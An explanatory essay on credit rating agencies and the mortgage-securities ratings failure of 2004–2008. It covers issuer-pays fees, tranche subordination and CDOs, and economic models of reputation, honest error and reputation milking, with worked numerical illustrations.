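# Credit rating agencies and the failure of reputation to discipline structured-finance ratings

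## How mortgage securities were built, rated and paid for

A credit rating agency is a company that grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Their main customers are the borrowers, who pay to have their own bonds graded, an arrangement called issuer-pays. This raises the worry that an agency will inflate its grades to please the borrower. The agencies' usual reply was that their business depended on their reputation, meaning investors' belief that the ratings were honest and accurate, and that they would not sacrifice it for a fee. Between 2004 and 2007 they gave their top grade to huge quantities of securities backed by American home loans. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that Moody's alone downgraded 36,346 structured securities in 2007 and 2008, most of them tied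 to mortgages.

Economists still disagree about why reputation failed to discipline the ratings. The agencies may have made an honest mistake about house prices. They may have profited from their good reputation while it lasted, or issuers may have played them off against one another. Or perhaps the ratings were valuable mainly because financial rules required them, whether or not they were accurate. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the agencies were rating and how they earned money from it.

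### What a rating means

A rating is an opinion about credit risk, expressed as a letter grade. S&P's scale has 22 steps, including pluses and minuses, and runs from AAA down to D, for a bond already in default. Moody's uses slightly different notation that starts at Aaa. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade"; the rest are speculative, or junk. An S&P rating reflects the probability of default, while Moody's and Fitch also consider how much an investor would recover afterwards (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010, *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*). All the agencies' ratings cover only credit risk, so a AAA bond can still be overpriced.

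The agencies also said that a rating meant the same thing wherever it appeared. S&P described its ratings in 2007 as "a uniform measure of credit quality globally and across all types of debt instruments". Moody's wrote in 2004 that its opinions were comparable regardless of country, industry or asset class. It had conceded earlier that nobody could produce constant default rates in practice, but it named stable *expected* default rates, across rating categories and over time, as one of its goals. These statements implied that a AAA bond backed by Florida mortgages carried about the same risk as a AAA bond from an industrial company, and that a AAA from 2006 was as good as one from 2001. Investors who knew little about mortgages could therefore buy on the rating alone. Outsiders can also use the agencies' own statements to check whether standards slipped.

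### From subscribers to issuers

John Moody sold the first public bond ratings to investors in 1909, in a manual on American railroad bonds. Within fifteen years, Poor's, Standard Statistics (the two merged in 1941) and Fitch were also selling ratings to investors. This subscription model lasted until the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the agencies began charging issuers and giving the ratings to the public for free.

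White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, writes that nobody has thoroughly explored why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers, but he offers two likely reasons. First, high-speed photocopiers were spreading, and rating manuals that any office could copy were hard to sell. Second, issuers had come to need ratings if they wanted banks and insurers to consider their bonds, so they had good reason to pay. Since 1936 federal regulators had allowed banks to buy only bonds rated investment grade in "recognized rating manuals", and state insurance regulators later built ratings into their own rules.

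The agencies gained official status in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wanted brokers to hold more capital against riskier bonds and to use ratings to measure the risk. To define whose ratings counted, the SEC created a category called the Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO) and immediately placed Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Bank, insurance and pension regulators soon adopted the category too. Over the next 25 years the SEC admitted only four more firms, without ever setting formal criteria for admission. All four were lost to mergers, leaving only the original three at the end of 2000. *Credit rating industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) gives the usual estimate of their market shares as 40% each for Moody's and S&P and 15% for Fitch.

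### A billion dollars of mortgages

A residential mortgage-backed security, or RMBS, is a bond paid from a pool of home loans. Suppose an investment bank, acting as arranger, buys $1 billion of mortgages from the lenders who made them and sells them to a trust, a legal shell that keeps the loans out of creditors' reach if a lender or the bank goes bankrupt. The trust raises the money by selling bonds. The arranger ranks these bonds in classes called tranches, so investors don't all bear a proportional share of every loss. Repayments of principal go to the senior tranche first, while losses start with the lowest tranche and use it up before they reach the next.

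Say that the top $850 million of bonds carry a AAA rating. The other $150 million rank below them, and this 15% is the deal's subordination at the AAA level. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery define it for any rating R as

subordination below R = 1 − (face value of securities rated R or higher ÷ face value of all the mortgages)

which here gives 1 − 850/1,000, or 15%.

When a borrower stops paying and the foreclosed house sells for less than the loan on it, the pool takes a loss. If these losses reach 5% of the pool, or $50 million, the junior bondholders bear all of it. They still have $100 million, and the AAA holders lose nothing. If the losses reach 20%, or $200 million, the junior bonds are worthless and the AAA holders lose the remaining $50 million, about six cents on the dollar.

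Real deals divided the junior part into much thinner tranches. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) examines GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, a pool of about $881 million in subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit histories) from the lender New Century. It had five AAA tranches and twelve tranches below them. The last two columns below show the effect of the same 5% and 20% losses, using the tranche sizes in the deal's prospectus.

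| Class | S&P rating | Share of pool | Bears pool losses between | Share of class lost at 5% | Share of class lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (five classes) | AAA | 79.35% | 20.65% and 100% | 0% | 0% |
| M-1 | AA+ | 4.05% | 16.60% and 20.65% | 0% | 84% |
| M-2 to M-6 | AA to A− | 10.05% | 6.55% and 16.60% | 0% | 100% |
| M-7 | BBB+ | 1.40% | 5.15% and 6.55% | 0% | 100% |
| M-8 | BBB | 1.25% | 3.90% and 5.15% | 88% | 100% |
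| M-9 | BBB− | 0.80% | 3.10% and 3.90% | 100% | 100% |
| B-1 and B-2 | BB+ and BB | 1.70% | 1.40% and 3.10% | 100% | 100% |
| X | unrated | 1.40% | 0% and 1.40% | 100% | 100% |

The tranches near the bottom are very thin. If losses reach 5% of the pool, the BBB class loses nearly nine-tenths of its principal, while the BBB+ class, one notch up, loses nothing. The BBB− class starts losing principal when pool losses pass 3.1% and is wiped out at 3.9%. To compensate for this risk, the trust paid BBB− investors 2.05 percentage points over LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate, compared with 0.07 to 0.24 points for the AAA classes.

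The table somewhat overstates how exposed the tranches were to losses, because these deals had another cushion. The borrowers in the New Century pool paid 8.30% interest on average, and about 2.11% a year was left over after the trust had paid its bondholders and its other costs. This "excess spread" absorbs losses before any tranche does. Dealers estimated that losses had to reach about 9% before the average BBB− bond lost any principal, roughly twice what its subordination alone would suggest. Even so, Ashcraft and Schuermann used UBS's method and data up to August 2007 to project lifetime losses of 8.58% for this pool, and about 17% on more conservative assumptions.

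The agency decides how large a loss cushion, or subordination, each rating requires. Its analysts simulate many possible paths for house prices and interest rates, and run the loans through each path to estimate a distribution of losses for the pool. They use that distribution to set the subordination, after giving credit for protections such as excess spread. They then adjust for factors the model handles badly, such as the quality of the lender. Riskier loans need more subordination for the same rating.

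A lax rating in this market can take the form of a AAA tranche that is slightly too large, say $880 million where $850 million would have been right, which leaves too thin a cushion against losses. The extra $30 million benefits the arranger because AAA bonds pay the lowest interest, so a larger AAA tranche makes the deal cheaper to fund. In the 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007 that Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery studied, AAA bonds made up 82.4% of the average subprime deal and 93.1% of the average Alt-A deal. Alt-A borrowers had better credit records than subprime borrowers, but many had given little or no proof of their income or assets.

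### Mortgage bonds made into CDOs

The classes between the AAA bonds and the bottom of the deal are called mezzanine tranches. Arrangers reused them in collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which repeat the procedure with bonds in place of loans. An arranger might put the BBB tranches of a hundred different RMBS deals in a new trust and sell a new set of ranked claims on them. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that the AAA share of structured deals was typically 70% to 85%, whatever the collateral. A CDO backed entirely by BBB bonds could therefore issue AAA bonds.

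If the hundred tranches fail a few at a time, for unrelated reasons, the senior claim on all of them is much safer than any one. But these tranches all depend on American house prices, and they are thin. If a CDO holds only tranches like M-9 above, then once losses (net of excess spread) pass 3.9% in every pool, all hundred of its bonds are worthless, and so is its AAA tranche. The safety of the AAA tranche therefore depends on how likely the pools are to go bad together.

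In practice the collateral was not very varied. In the CDOs of asset-backed securities that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, about 70% of the underlying securities on average were RMBS or home-equity bonds, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters of the collateral came from mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. The agencies also calculated a CDO's subordination directly from the ratings of the bonds inside it, so overly generous ratings on the mortgage bonds made the CDO's ratings too generous as well. Global CDO issuance rose from $157 billion in 2004 to $552 billion in 2006.

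### Fees, revenue and the defence from reputation

The law professor John Coffee described the payment terms to Congress in 2008, in testimony that Jeon and Lovo quote. The agency collects one fee for consulting with the issuer, explaining its model and indicating the likely rating, and a second fee for delivering the final rating. If the issuer dislikes the likely rating, it can decline to buy the final one. The agency then earns less for the same analytical work, and investors never learn what the likely rating was.

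A typical fee for rating a long-term corporate bond was 4 to 5 hundredths of a percent of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million issue. The rate for structured deals was more than double that, according to press reports that Ashcraft and Schuermann cite. As a rough illustration, the fee on the billion-dollar deal above would be $800,000 to $1 million at exactly double the corporate rate.

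There were many such deals. The three agencies' combined rating revenue grew by 17% a year from 1998 to 2005, reaching $4.9 billion. Moody's, the only one of the three that publishes full accounts of its own, took in $2.26 billion in 2007, including $1.78 billion from ratings. According to the advocacy group Demos, Moody's profits quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and its profit margins were the highest in the S&P 500 in five of those years. Structured finance, which covers securities that are ranked claims on pools of assets, supplied 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006.

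Roughly 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, against less than 1% of corporate issues. An arranger asks the agency what a AAA rating requires and designs a tranche to meet it, whereas a company's credit quality is largely fixed, so the gap does not prove that the agencies were lax. Still, a grade that hardly any company could get had become routine in the agencies' most lucrative line of work.

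People raised the conflict of interest from the beginning. When S&P started charging cities and states for rating their bonds in 1968, the *New York Times* asked Brenton Harries, an S&P vice president, whether the fees might create one, and he said they would not. For about thirty years he seemed to be right, and White found no noticeable case in the 1980s and 1990s of an agency giving in to pressure from an issuer. Slides from a Competition Policy International webinar attribute this to the agencies' concern for their long-run reputations and to the spread of their business over thousands of corporate and government issuers. Subprime RMBS issuance was much more concentrated, with ten issuers accounting for about 63% of the volume in 2006.

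The agencies argued that no single fee could be worth losing their reputation, and the arithmetic is hard to fault. A $1 million fee was less than a tenth of 1% of Moody's rating revenue in 2007, and all of that revenue depended on investors continuing to care about its ratings. The defence rests on a condition set out by Jeon and Lovo, that an agency's reputation must be worth more to it than whatever it gains by certifying falsely. That condition clearly held for one mortgage deal, but it is much less clear that it held for a whole line of business worth 44% of revenue.

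## The case that reputation works and that 2008 was an honest error

Long before the mortgage boom, economists had worked out when a good name is worth more than the gains from cheating. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market with no courts to enforce promises. Customers can't check quality before they buy, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. The only penalty for sellers who cheat is that everyone stops buying from them.

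Competition alone won't keep such a seller honest. If it pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest seller earns nothing beyond its costs and has nothing to lose. It can make a quick profit by passing off a cheap product as a good one. Customers can work this out too, so they refuse to pay for anything better than the lowest quality. The way out is for customers to pay more than the product costs to make. An honest seller then earns a profit in every period, and a cheat gives up all the later ones. If H is the profit from a period of honest selling, C the profit from one period of cheating and r the interest rate per period, honesty pays when

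H / r > C / (1 + r), which is the same as C / H < (1 + r) / r.

At an interest rate of 5% the right-hand side is 21, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the usual profit before customers find out. Klein and Leffler credit the basic idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than other workmen of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

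Moody's high profit margins may be a sign of how much there was to gain from pleasing issuers, but on Klein and Leffler's account they are also what an agency stands to lose, so an agency that barely covered its costs would have less reason to be honest.

### Reputation when the issuer pays

Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, apply this logic to agencies paid by issuers. In their model, an issuer wants an honest agency because a rating that investors don't believe doesn't change the bond's price, so the issuer has no reason to buy it.

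In the model an agency charges a fee c for each rating and spends e on the analysis. It values a dollar next period at β dollars today, where β is a little below 1. An agency that does the work earns c − e on each rating in every period, which is worth (c − e)/(1 − β) in total. An agency that skips the work and hands out grades at random keeps the whole fee, but only once, because investors see how risky each bond really was at the end of the period. Honesty therefore pays when

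(c − e)/(1 − β) > c, which simplifies to e < βc.

With a fee of $1 million and a β of 0.95, an agency should do the analysis properly as long as it costs less than $950,000. This condition is the same whether the issuer or the investor pays the fee. Cole and Cooley think the fee probably includes a profit that competition can't remove, since an agency that cut its price any further would lose its reason to be honest. They consider this the most plausible description of an industry that three firms have long dominated.

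An honest rating in this model is the best forecast the agency could make with the information it had at the time. So an agency can be honest and still badly wrong, which is what the agencies say happened with mortgages.

The model shows that reputation *can* keep agencies honest, not that it must, because it also has an outcome in which nobody trusts ratings and nobody buys them. The inequality also assumes that a cheating agency gains only by saving on analysis, while an agency rating mortgage bonds could also hope to win more deals by accepting a larger AAA tranche. Suppose that honest analysis costs half the fee, and that a lax agency does none. If investors find out after a year, the lax agency has to sell ten times its usual number of ratings in that year to come out ahead. If they take five years, it has to sell only slightly more than twice the usual number each year. The argument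 from reputation is therefore much weaker for mortgage bonds, which can take years to go wrong, than for products whose faults show up quickly.

Cole and Cooley blame regulators for relying on ratings, and don't claim that the mortgage ratings were purely an accident. A bank may be allowed to buy only bonds in the safest rating category, while deposit insurance gives it a reason to take risks. An agency that gives its top grade to somewhat riskier bonds lets the bank earn a higher yield without breaking the rules. The bank knows what it is buying, the bond's price reflects the true risk, and the agency sells more ratings. The agency's other kinds of ratings can stay accurate, so its reputation suffers only in the market where it lowered its standards. For mortgage securities, Cole and Cooley write, the trade-off seems to have been "tilted sharply in favor of deviating", which may explain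 why all the major agencies did it.

*Credit ratings and regulatory risk weights* allows for honest error. It says virtually everyone in the market, including the Federal Reserve, underestimated the dangers of subprime loans, which it calls an "obvious fact." But it still relies on regulation to explain why reputation stopped working after so many years.

The paper discloses that Cooley had been a member of S&P's board of managers and was a consultant to the company in 2014. These ties are a reason for care with the paper's more sweeping claim that regulators' obsession with issuer-pays was largely "a distraction", though they don't affect its algebra. A revised version, Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, leaves that line out of its abstract. It finds that investors buy too little information when they can free-ride on one another, and that issuers who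 pay can hide the ratings they dislike. It still attributes more of the problem to regulation than to who pays.

### What the agencies say they foresaw

The agencies told Congress that they had noticed lending getting worse and had responded, but hadn't expected anything so severe. Michael Kanef, who ran the Moody's group that rated mortgage securities, gave the company's version to the Senate Banking Committee in September 2007, when the downgrades had just begun (Kanef 2007, *Testimony of Michael Kanef*).

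Kanef said that Moody's had published warnings about weaker lending standards and inflated house prices since July 2003. It had also raised its loss expectations for subprime pools, and the protection it required, by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. If it had expected a pool to lose 5% in 2003, for example, it would have expected a similar pool to lose 6.5% by 2006. Lenders had been making very risky loans. Then house prices fell across the country, and lenders suddenly tightened their terms, which stranded borrowers who needed to refinance. Kanef called the fall in house prices the most important of these three problems for subprime loans. By July 2007 prices had fallen year over year for twelve straight months, the longest such decline since 1969.

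The timing of the bad news gives his account some support. In January 2007, serious delinquencies on the 2006 loans looked much like those on loans from 2000 and 2001, around the previous property downturn. By July, 8.6% of the 2006 loans were seriously delinquent ten months after the securities were issued, nearly twice the rate for 2001. Moody's had by then downgraded or put under review about $25 billion of the $460 billion of 2006 subprime securities it had rated. None of these were Aaa bonds backed by first mortgages. Kanef said that acting earlier would have meant downgrading the whole $460 billion, because Moody's couldn't yet tell the good pools from the bad.

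He also pointed out that Moody's never saw individual loan files. It relied on data from lenders and investment banks, so if borrowers or brokers lied about incomes, the ratings would be wrong. This helps explain how honest analysts could have been misled, though Moody's knew nobody on its staff was checking the files.

The 30% figure is harder to judge. If the loans had become 20% riskier, Moody's had tightened its standards, but if they had become 60% riskier, it had loosened them even though every deal carried more protection than before. Ashcraft and his co-authors later tried to measure which had happened. The early warnings also both support and weaken the case for an honest error, since a company that had been writing about inflated house prices since 2003 can claim to have been surprised by the size of the fall, but not by the fall itself.

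Sharma (2009), the president of S&P, makes a similar case for his firm in *Testimony of Deven Sharma*. He told a House subcommittee that the ratings "were not venal". S&P had used data going back to the Great Depression and assumed some decline in housing, he said, but like "virtually every other market participant and observer", it had failed to expect what happened.

His best evidence comes from outside housing. S&P had given AAA ratings to more than 6,000 asset-backed securities that didn't involve mortgages. In July 2009, after a severe financial crisis, about 90% of them were still AAA, and only four had defaulted. Issuers had paid for those ratings too, and S&P had used the same general process. If payment by issuers had corrupted all the agencies' structured-finance ratings, these ratings should have collapsed as well.

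This is good evidence that ratings were not corrupt in general, but weaker evidence that the mortgage ratings were honest, because the temptation may have been greater in mortgages, where business was booming and a few large issuers supplied most of the deals. Sharma also said that only 0.77% of the AAA ratings S&P had given to RMBS since 1978 had ended in default. But that figure combines the boom with decades of safer lending, and the bonds from the boom were only two to four years old when he spoke.

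### Did people in the business see it coming?

Executives defending their companies have an incentive to say that nobody saw the crash coming. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested that claim by examining how midlevel managers in securitized finance, the business of turning loans into bonds, bought and sold their own homes between 2004 and 2006. Someone who expected a crash might sell a house near the peak, or at least avoid buying a bigger one.

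The average securitization manager neither timed the housing market nor was cautious in personal home transactions, and some groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) report little sign that the managers did better than control groups with no inside knowledge of the mortgage business. They take this as evidence against the popular belief that Wall Street employees knowingly ignored the danger.

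People who expected house prices to collapse would have had little reason to put more of their own money into houses, so the study is the best support for the claim that the surprise was genuine, at least among the people who packaged the loans. But most of them weren't the people who rated the loans, and an average can hide a minority who knew better. A home is also a place to live, so some people will keep one even if they expect its price to fall. More importantly, an analyst could believe that house prices would hold up and still know that a particular AAA tranche was too large for the loans behind it.

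The 2012 version also reports that real estate lawyers, a sophisticated group outside securitization, did better in their own home transactions than securitization managers did. The lawyers may only have been lucky, but the result suggests that some people close to the housing market judged it better than Wall Street did, which would weaken the claim that the crash was unforeseeable.

### How a small error can ruin a AAA bond

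Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) argue in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that dividing a pool of loans or bonds into ranked claims magnifies any error in judging the pool's risk, especially errors about whether the loans or bonds will default together. This could explain how an honest mistake about house prices destroyed even bonds designed to survive large losses.

Suppose a simplified CDO holds 100 bonds of equal size. Each has a 5% chance of defaulting, and a bond that defaults pays nothing. The senior claim covers 85% of the pool, so it loses money only if more than 15 bonds default. If the bonds default independently, that almost never happens.

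We now add a small chance of a national housing slump in which each bond has a 50% chance of defaulting. For a fair comparison, we lower the default rate outside slumps so that each bond's overall chance of default is still 5%. The figures below follow from these assumptions.

| Chance of a slump | Correlation between any two bonds' defaults | Chance that the senior claim loses money |
|---|---|---|
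| None | 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1% |
| 2% | 0.09 | 2% |

The individual bonds are equally risky in every row, and the pool has the same expected loss. But the senior claim is about 20 times as likely to lose money when the chance of a slump is 2% as when it is 0.1%. An analyst who correctly estimated the risk of the average bond could therefore still badly misjudge the risk of an AAA tranche built from such bonds.

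Experience would do little to correct the mistake. If the true chance of a slump is 2%, about 4% of the bonds default when there isn't one, so the pool looks slightly safer than expected and the senior claim pays in full. A AAA rating that is far too generous can therefore look perfect for years. This is also a problem for the argument from reputation, which depends on investors finding out about bad ratings reasonably soon.

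Coval and colleagues explain how an honest error could have happened, but they also make it harder to excuse. They find that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were "extraordinarily confident" in their estimates of default risk and correlation. Suppose an analyst in the example can't tell whether the chance of a slump is 0.1% or 2%, and thinks both equally likely. The senior claim then has about a 1% chance of losing money, ten times the optimistic figure. An analyst who admitted being unsure would have required a much thicker cushion. The agencies must have been overconfident as well as unlucky, and the fees may have made it easier for them to be overconfident.

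### What would refute the view

If the agencies made an honest error about house prices, their mistakes should not have depended on their financial interests. An agency should have required the same subordination from a large issuer and a small one with identical loans. It should also have asked for more protection against every risk it could already see, such as low-documentation loans, and followed its own models even when that meant losing a deal. The number of downgrades can't distinguish honest error from other explanations, because a sincere mistake about house prices would also have produced thousands of them.

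Evidence that large issuers got easier terms, or that agencies overrode their models to make AAA tranches bigger, would count heavily against the view. So would internal emails in which analysts admitted they didn't believe their own ratings. None of this would show that the agencies foresaw the crash. They could have been honestly wrong about house prices and also lax about the ratings, in which case honest error would explain only part of the failure.

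In Klein and Leffler's theory, reputation keeps a seller honest because customers leave once they discover that it has cheated. If investors concluded that the agencies had cheated in rating mortgage securities and the agencies still kept most of their business, the threat of losing customers was always weaker than the theory requires. But if investors believed that the agencies had made an honest mistake, they had less reason to leave, and the agencies' survival would be much weaker evidence against the theory.

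## The case that agencies build a reputation and then spend it

An agency that cares only about money may still rate honestly for years, because its ratings are worth buying only while investors trust them. The same agency may turn lax once it can earn more by abusing that trust than by keeping it. Economists say an agency is milking its reputation when it collects fees for lax ratings that investors still believe. The idea keeps Klein and Leffler's comparison between the profits from honesty and from cheating, but lets both change over time. Reputation could therefore have kept the agencies honest in 1990 but not in 2005, with the same sort of people in charge.

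### An agency that may only be acting honest

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, test the agencies' defence in a formal model. A single agency rates every issue, and investors don't know whether it is committed or opportunistic. A committed agency always reports what it finds, while an opportunistic one gives whatever rating will earn it the most over time. The agency's reputation is how likely investors think it is that the agency is committed.

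The issuer pays the agency's fee only if the rating is high and the issue goes ahead, and it drops the project if the rating is low. Jeon and Lovo explain that the fee in this model rises with the agency's reputation, because a high rating raises the bond's price more when investors trust it. So an opportunistic agency rating a bad issue can either give a low rating and earn nothing, or give a high one, collect the fee and risk exposure.

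Investors learn which kind of agency they face by watching for defaults. Suppose that one issue in five is bad, that bad issues default 10% of the time and that good ones never do. Investors think an opportunistic agency would give every bad issue a top rating, so they expect 2% of its top-rated bonds to default, compared with none from a committed agency. If they start out thinking the two kinds equally likely, one repaid bond raises the agency's reputation from 50% to only 50.5%. Reaching 90% takes 109 repaid bonds in a row, and a single default then cuts the reputation to zero.

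A clean record raises the agency's reputation only because investors think an opportunistic agency might have behaved worse. If they were sure that even an opportunistic agency was currently being honest, they could not infer from a year without defaults whether the agency was opportunistic. In a related model by Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013), an agency can impress investors more quickly by publishing harsh ratings that nobody asked for, which show that it can resist the temptation to inflate. The harsh ratings also frighten issuers into paying more for a rating of their own.

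Mathis and colleagues find that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Suppose lax ratings of mortgage bonds would bring in an extra $10 million, with a 5% chance that investors find out and abandon the agency altogether. If the agency rates only mortgage bonds and its future business is worth $100 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so lax ratings are profitable. If it also has a corporate-bond business worth $200 million, the expected loss rises to $15 million, which is more than the agency would gain.

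This protection disappears if investors keep relying on the agency's corporate ratings after they stop believing its mortgage ratings, as Cole and Cooley assume. On their assumption, the 56% of Moody's 2006 revenue that came from outside structured finance gave it no incentive to rate mortgage securities honestly. In the model of Mathis and colleagues, all of that revenue was at stake.

When complex products are a major source of income, an opportunistic agency is lax with some probability whatever its reputation, and Mathis and colleagues show that it becomes lax with certainty once its reputation is good enough. The most trusted agency has the most to lose, but it also gains the most from lying. An agency that can charge only $200,000 for a rating today, but hopes to charge $1 million once investors trust it, would gain little by lying now and would put those larger fees at risk. An agency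 that already charges $1 million gains five times as much from the same lie and has no higher fees to look forward to.

Reputation can also go in cycles, even if the economy doesn't change. Suppose we change the illustration slightly so that good issues also default, but only 0.5% of the time. A default now lowers the agency's reputation from 90% to 65%, but doesn't prove that the agency is opportunistic. If investors still expect an opportunistic agency to pass everything, the agency needs 82 repaid bonds in a row to get back to 90%. While its reputation is low, it has more to gain from being careful. As its reputation recovers, so does the temptation to pass bad issues.

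Enron is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agencies built a reputation over thirty years and then spent it. All three agencies rated the energy company investment grade until a few days before it went bankrupt in late 2001, and the press and Congress criticised them heavily for it. If agencies become careful after an embarrassment, they should have been unusually careful in the years that followed, when the mortgage boom got going. Perhaps investors saw Enron as a corporate failure that had no bearing on mortgage bonds. Or the agencies may have lost so little business over the criticism that they had no need to rebuild their reputation.

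### The price of a careless rating

An agency can exploit its reputation without lying, by spending too little on analysis. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010) model this choice in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* and take no position on whether agencies give bad ratings on purpose. In each period of their model, a single agency rates one new issue and decides how much to pay the analyst.

| Symbol | Meaning |
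|---|---|
| π | the fee, which the agency earns only for a good rating |
| λ | the share of issues that are good and never default |
| p | the probability that a bad issue defaults |
| w | the analyst's wage |
| z | the probability that the analyst recognises a bad issue, which rises with the wage |
| δ | the value today of a dollar next period |
| V | the total value of the agency's business while investors trust it |

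Analysts always recognise a good issue, so all their mistakes consist of passing bad ones. If an issue with a good rating defaults, investors never again buy anything the agency has rated, and issuers stop coming. Let m stand for (1−λ)(1−z), the probability that an issue is bad and the analyst misses it. The value of the business is then

V = π(λ + m) − w + δ(1 − mp)V.

The first term is the fee multiplied by the probability of earning it. The agency earns the fee when the issue is good, which has probability λ, or when a bad issue gets past the analyst, which has probability m. The second term subtracts the wage. In the third, mp is the probability that a bad issue gets past the analyst and then defaults, which ends the business. Otherwise the agency enters the next period with a business still worth V.

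Catching a bad issue costs the agency the fee π. It also removes a probability p of losing the whole future business, worth δV today. Accuracy is therefore worth paying for only if

δpV > π.

When this holds, the agency raises the wage until another dollar spent on the analyst protects exactly one more dollar of business. Because better analysts cost more and more, the agency usually stops raising the wage well before it would catch every bad issue.

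A simplified example, which isn't from the paper, illustrates the sizes involved. We ignore wages, set the fee at 1 and suppose that 80% of issues are good and δ is 0.95. An honest agency earns 0.8 per period on average, so its business is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.95), or 16. Passing one bad issue earns 1 now and risks 0.95 × 16, or 15.2, so it is profitable if p is below 1/15.2, or about 6.6%.

That threshold seems lenient toward an agency that inflates ratings, because a security can be far too risky for a AAA rating and still repay 95% of the time. A AAA rating is meant to identify bonds that almost never default. A bond with a 2% chance of default doesn't deserve one, yet in this illustration the agency would profit from giving it one.

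### Why accuracy falls in a boom

In the main version of the model, conditions change from one period to the next, and each period's conditions are independent of the last. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro describe a boom as a time when fees are higher, bad issues are less likely to default, more of the issues are good and analysts are harder to hire. The agency then chooses a wage that satisfies

gain in z from another dollar of wage = 1 / [(1−λ)(δpE(V) − π)],

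where E(V) is the average value of the business across all possible conditions. Since today's boom says nothing about tomorrow, E(V) is the same in good times and bad. Each extra dollar of wage buys less accuracy than the one before, so anything that makes the right-hand side larger leads the agency to pay less.

A higher fee does this because the agency gives up more by refusing a bad issue, while its future earnings stay the same. A lower default probability makes exposure less likely. If more issues are good, a skilled analyst has fewer mistakes to prevent. In a tight labour market, the same money buys a worse analyst. In the illustration above, tripling only today's fee raises the threshold from 6.6% to 19.7%. An agency facing a 10% chance of default on a bad issue would therefore refuse it at the normal fee but pass it at the boom fee.

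Some evidence supports the part about analysts. According to a 2010 *New York Times* report quoted by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, companies like Goldman Sachs offered million-dollar pay packages at the height of the mortgage boom to people who had earned far less at the agencies. One analyst left Fitch for a financial company, and three others in his unit did the same around that time. In October 2006 an S&P employee complained of a "severe understaffing situation", but acknowledged that revenue showed no sign of it. This fits the model, though a firm can also be understaffed in a boom because its workload grew faster than it could hire staff.

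During a boom, an agency's analysts can miss more bad issues without its top-rated bonds defaulting more often, because bad issues are scarcer and less likely to fail. This makes it hard to tell from the agency's record whether it is spending its reputation. An outsider would learn more by comparing the ratings with the risks the agency could see at the time.

### Whether the boom will last

A one-period fee rise increases the agency's temptation to pass a bad issue, but a permanent rise also increases the value of its future business. If the fee in the illustration triples permanently, passing a bad issue earns 3 instead of 1, but the business is worth 48 instead of 16, so the threshold returns to 6.6%.

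Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010) call the effect of a permanent rise in fees on accuracy ambiguous. In their algebra, the effect has the same sign as δ(1+pλ) − 1, which is negative if bad issues never default. But in that case the agency would have no reason to pay for accuracy. The model assumes that it pays for some, which requires δpV > π, and this condition makes the expression positive. So, under the paper's own assumptions, a permanently higher fee seems always to improve ratings. The intuition is that fees go up while the cost of analysis doesn't, so profits, and with them the value of staying in business, rise faster than the temptation.

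One of the paper's numerical examples can be used to check this. The fee is 3, half the issues are good, half the bad ones default, δ is 0.95 and z is the square root of the wage. The agency's best choice is a wage of 0.463, at which it catches 68% of bad issues. That share falls to about 61% if the fee rises by 10% for one period only, and rises to about 81% if the increase is permanent.

Real booms last longer than one period but eventually end. The next table returns to the simple illustration, with the fee tripled during the boom. The boom has the same chance of ending after every period, and once it ends, the fee goes back to 1 permanently.

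| Expected length of the boom | Passing a bad issue pays if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 19.7% |
| 2 periods | 18.0% |
| 5 periods | 14.8% |
| 10 periods | 12.2% |
| For ever | 6.6% |

Even a boom expected to last ten periods nearly doubles the normal threshold. In the paper's results, too, longer booms make the agency more accurate in both booms and recessions, because they make staying in business more valuable. Longer recessions make it less accurate in both. The gap in accuracy between booms and recessions is widest when the two tend to alternate, because an agency in a recession is building its reputation for the boom ahead. When booms and recessions are equally long on average, making both longer narrows the gap.

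The agencies' expectations therefore matter a great deal, and we know little about them. Executives who thought the mortgage boom would run for decades had less reason to milk their agency's reputation than executives who thought it had a year left. If two agencies earn the same fees today, the one with better prospects should be more careful. This prediction helps to separate milking from honest error, because an agency that has simply misjudged house prices has no reason to follow that pattern, and an optimistic forecast would probably make its ratings worse.

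### Bonds that fail together

Suppose the agency now rates 100 issues a period instead of one at a time, that 20 of them are bad, and that the other assumptions stay the same. Honest ratings bring in 80 per period, so the business is worth 1,600, and being caught costs 1,520 in present value. Passing all 20 bad issues earns an extra 20, so it pays only if the probability that at least one of them defaults is below 20/1,520, or about 1.3%.

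If the bad issues default independently, a default on any of the twenty could expose the agency. The chance of at least one default stays under 1.3% only if each issue's chance is below about 0.07%. This gives the agency a very strong incentive to be honest, and an agency rating thousands of unrelated companies is in a similar position. According to slides from Competition Policy International, corporate bonds in the decades before 2000 were also simple enough for other analysts to spot a bad rating, so an agency could be caught even without a default.

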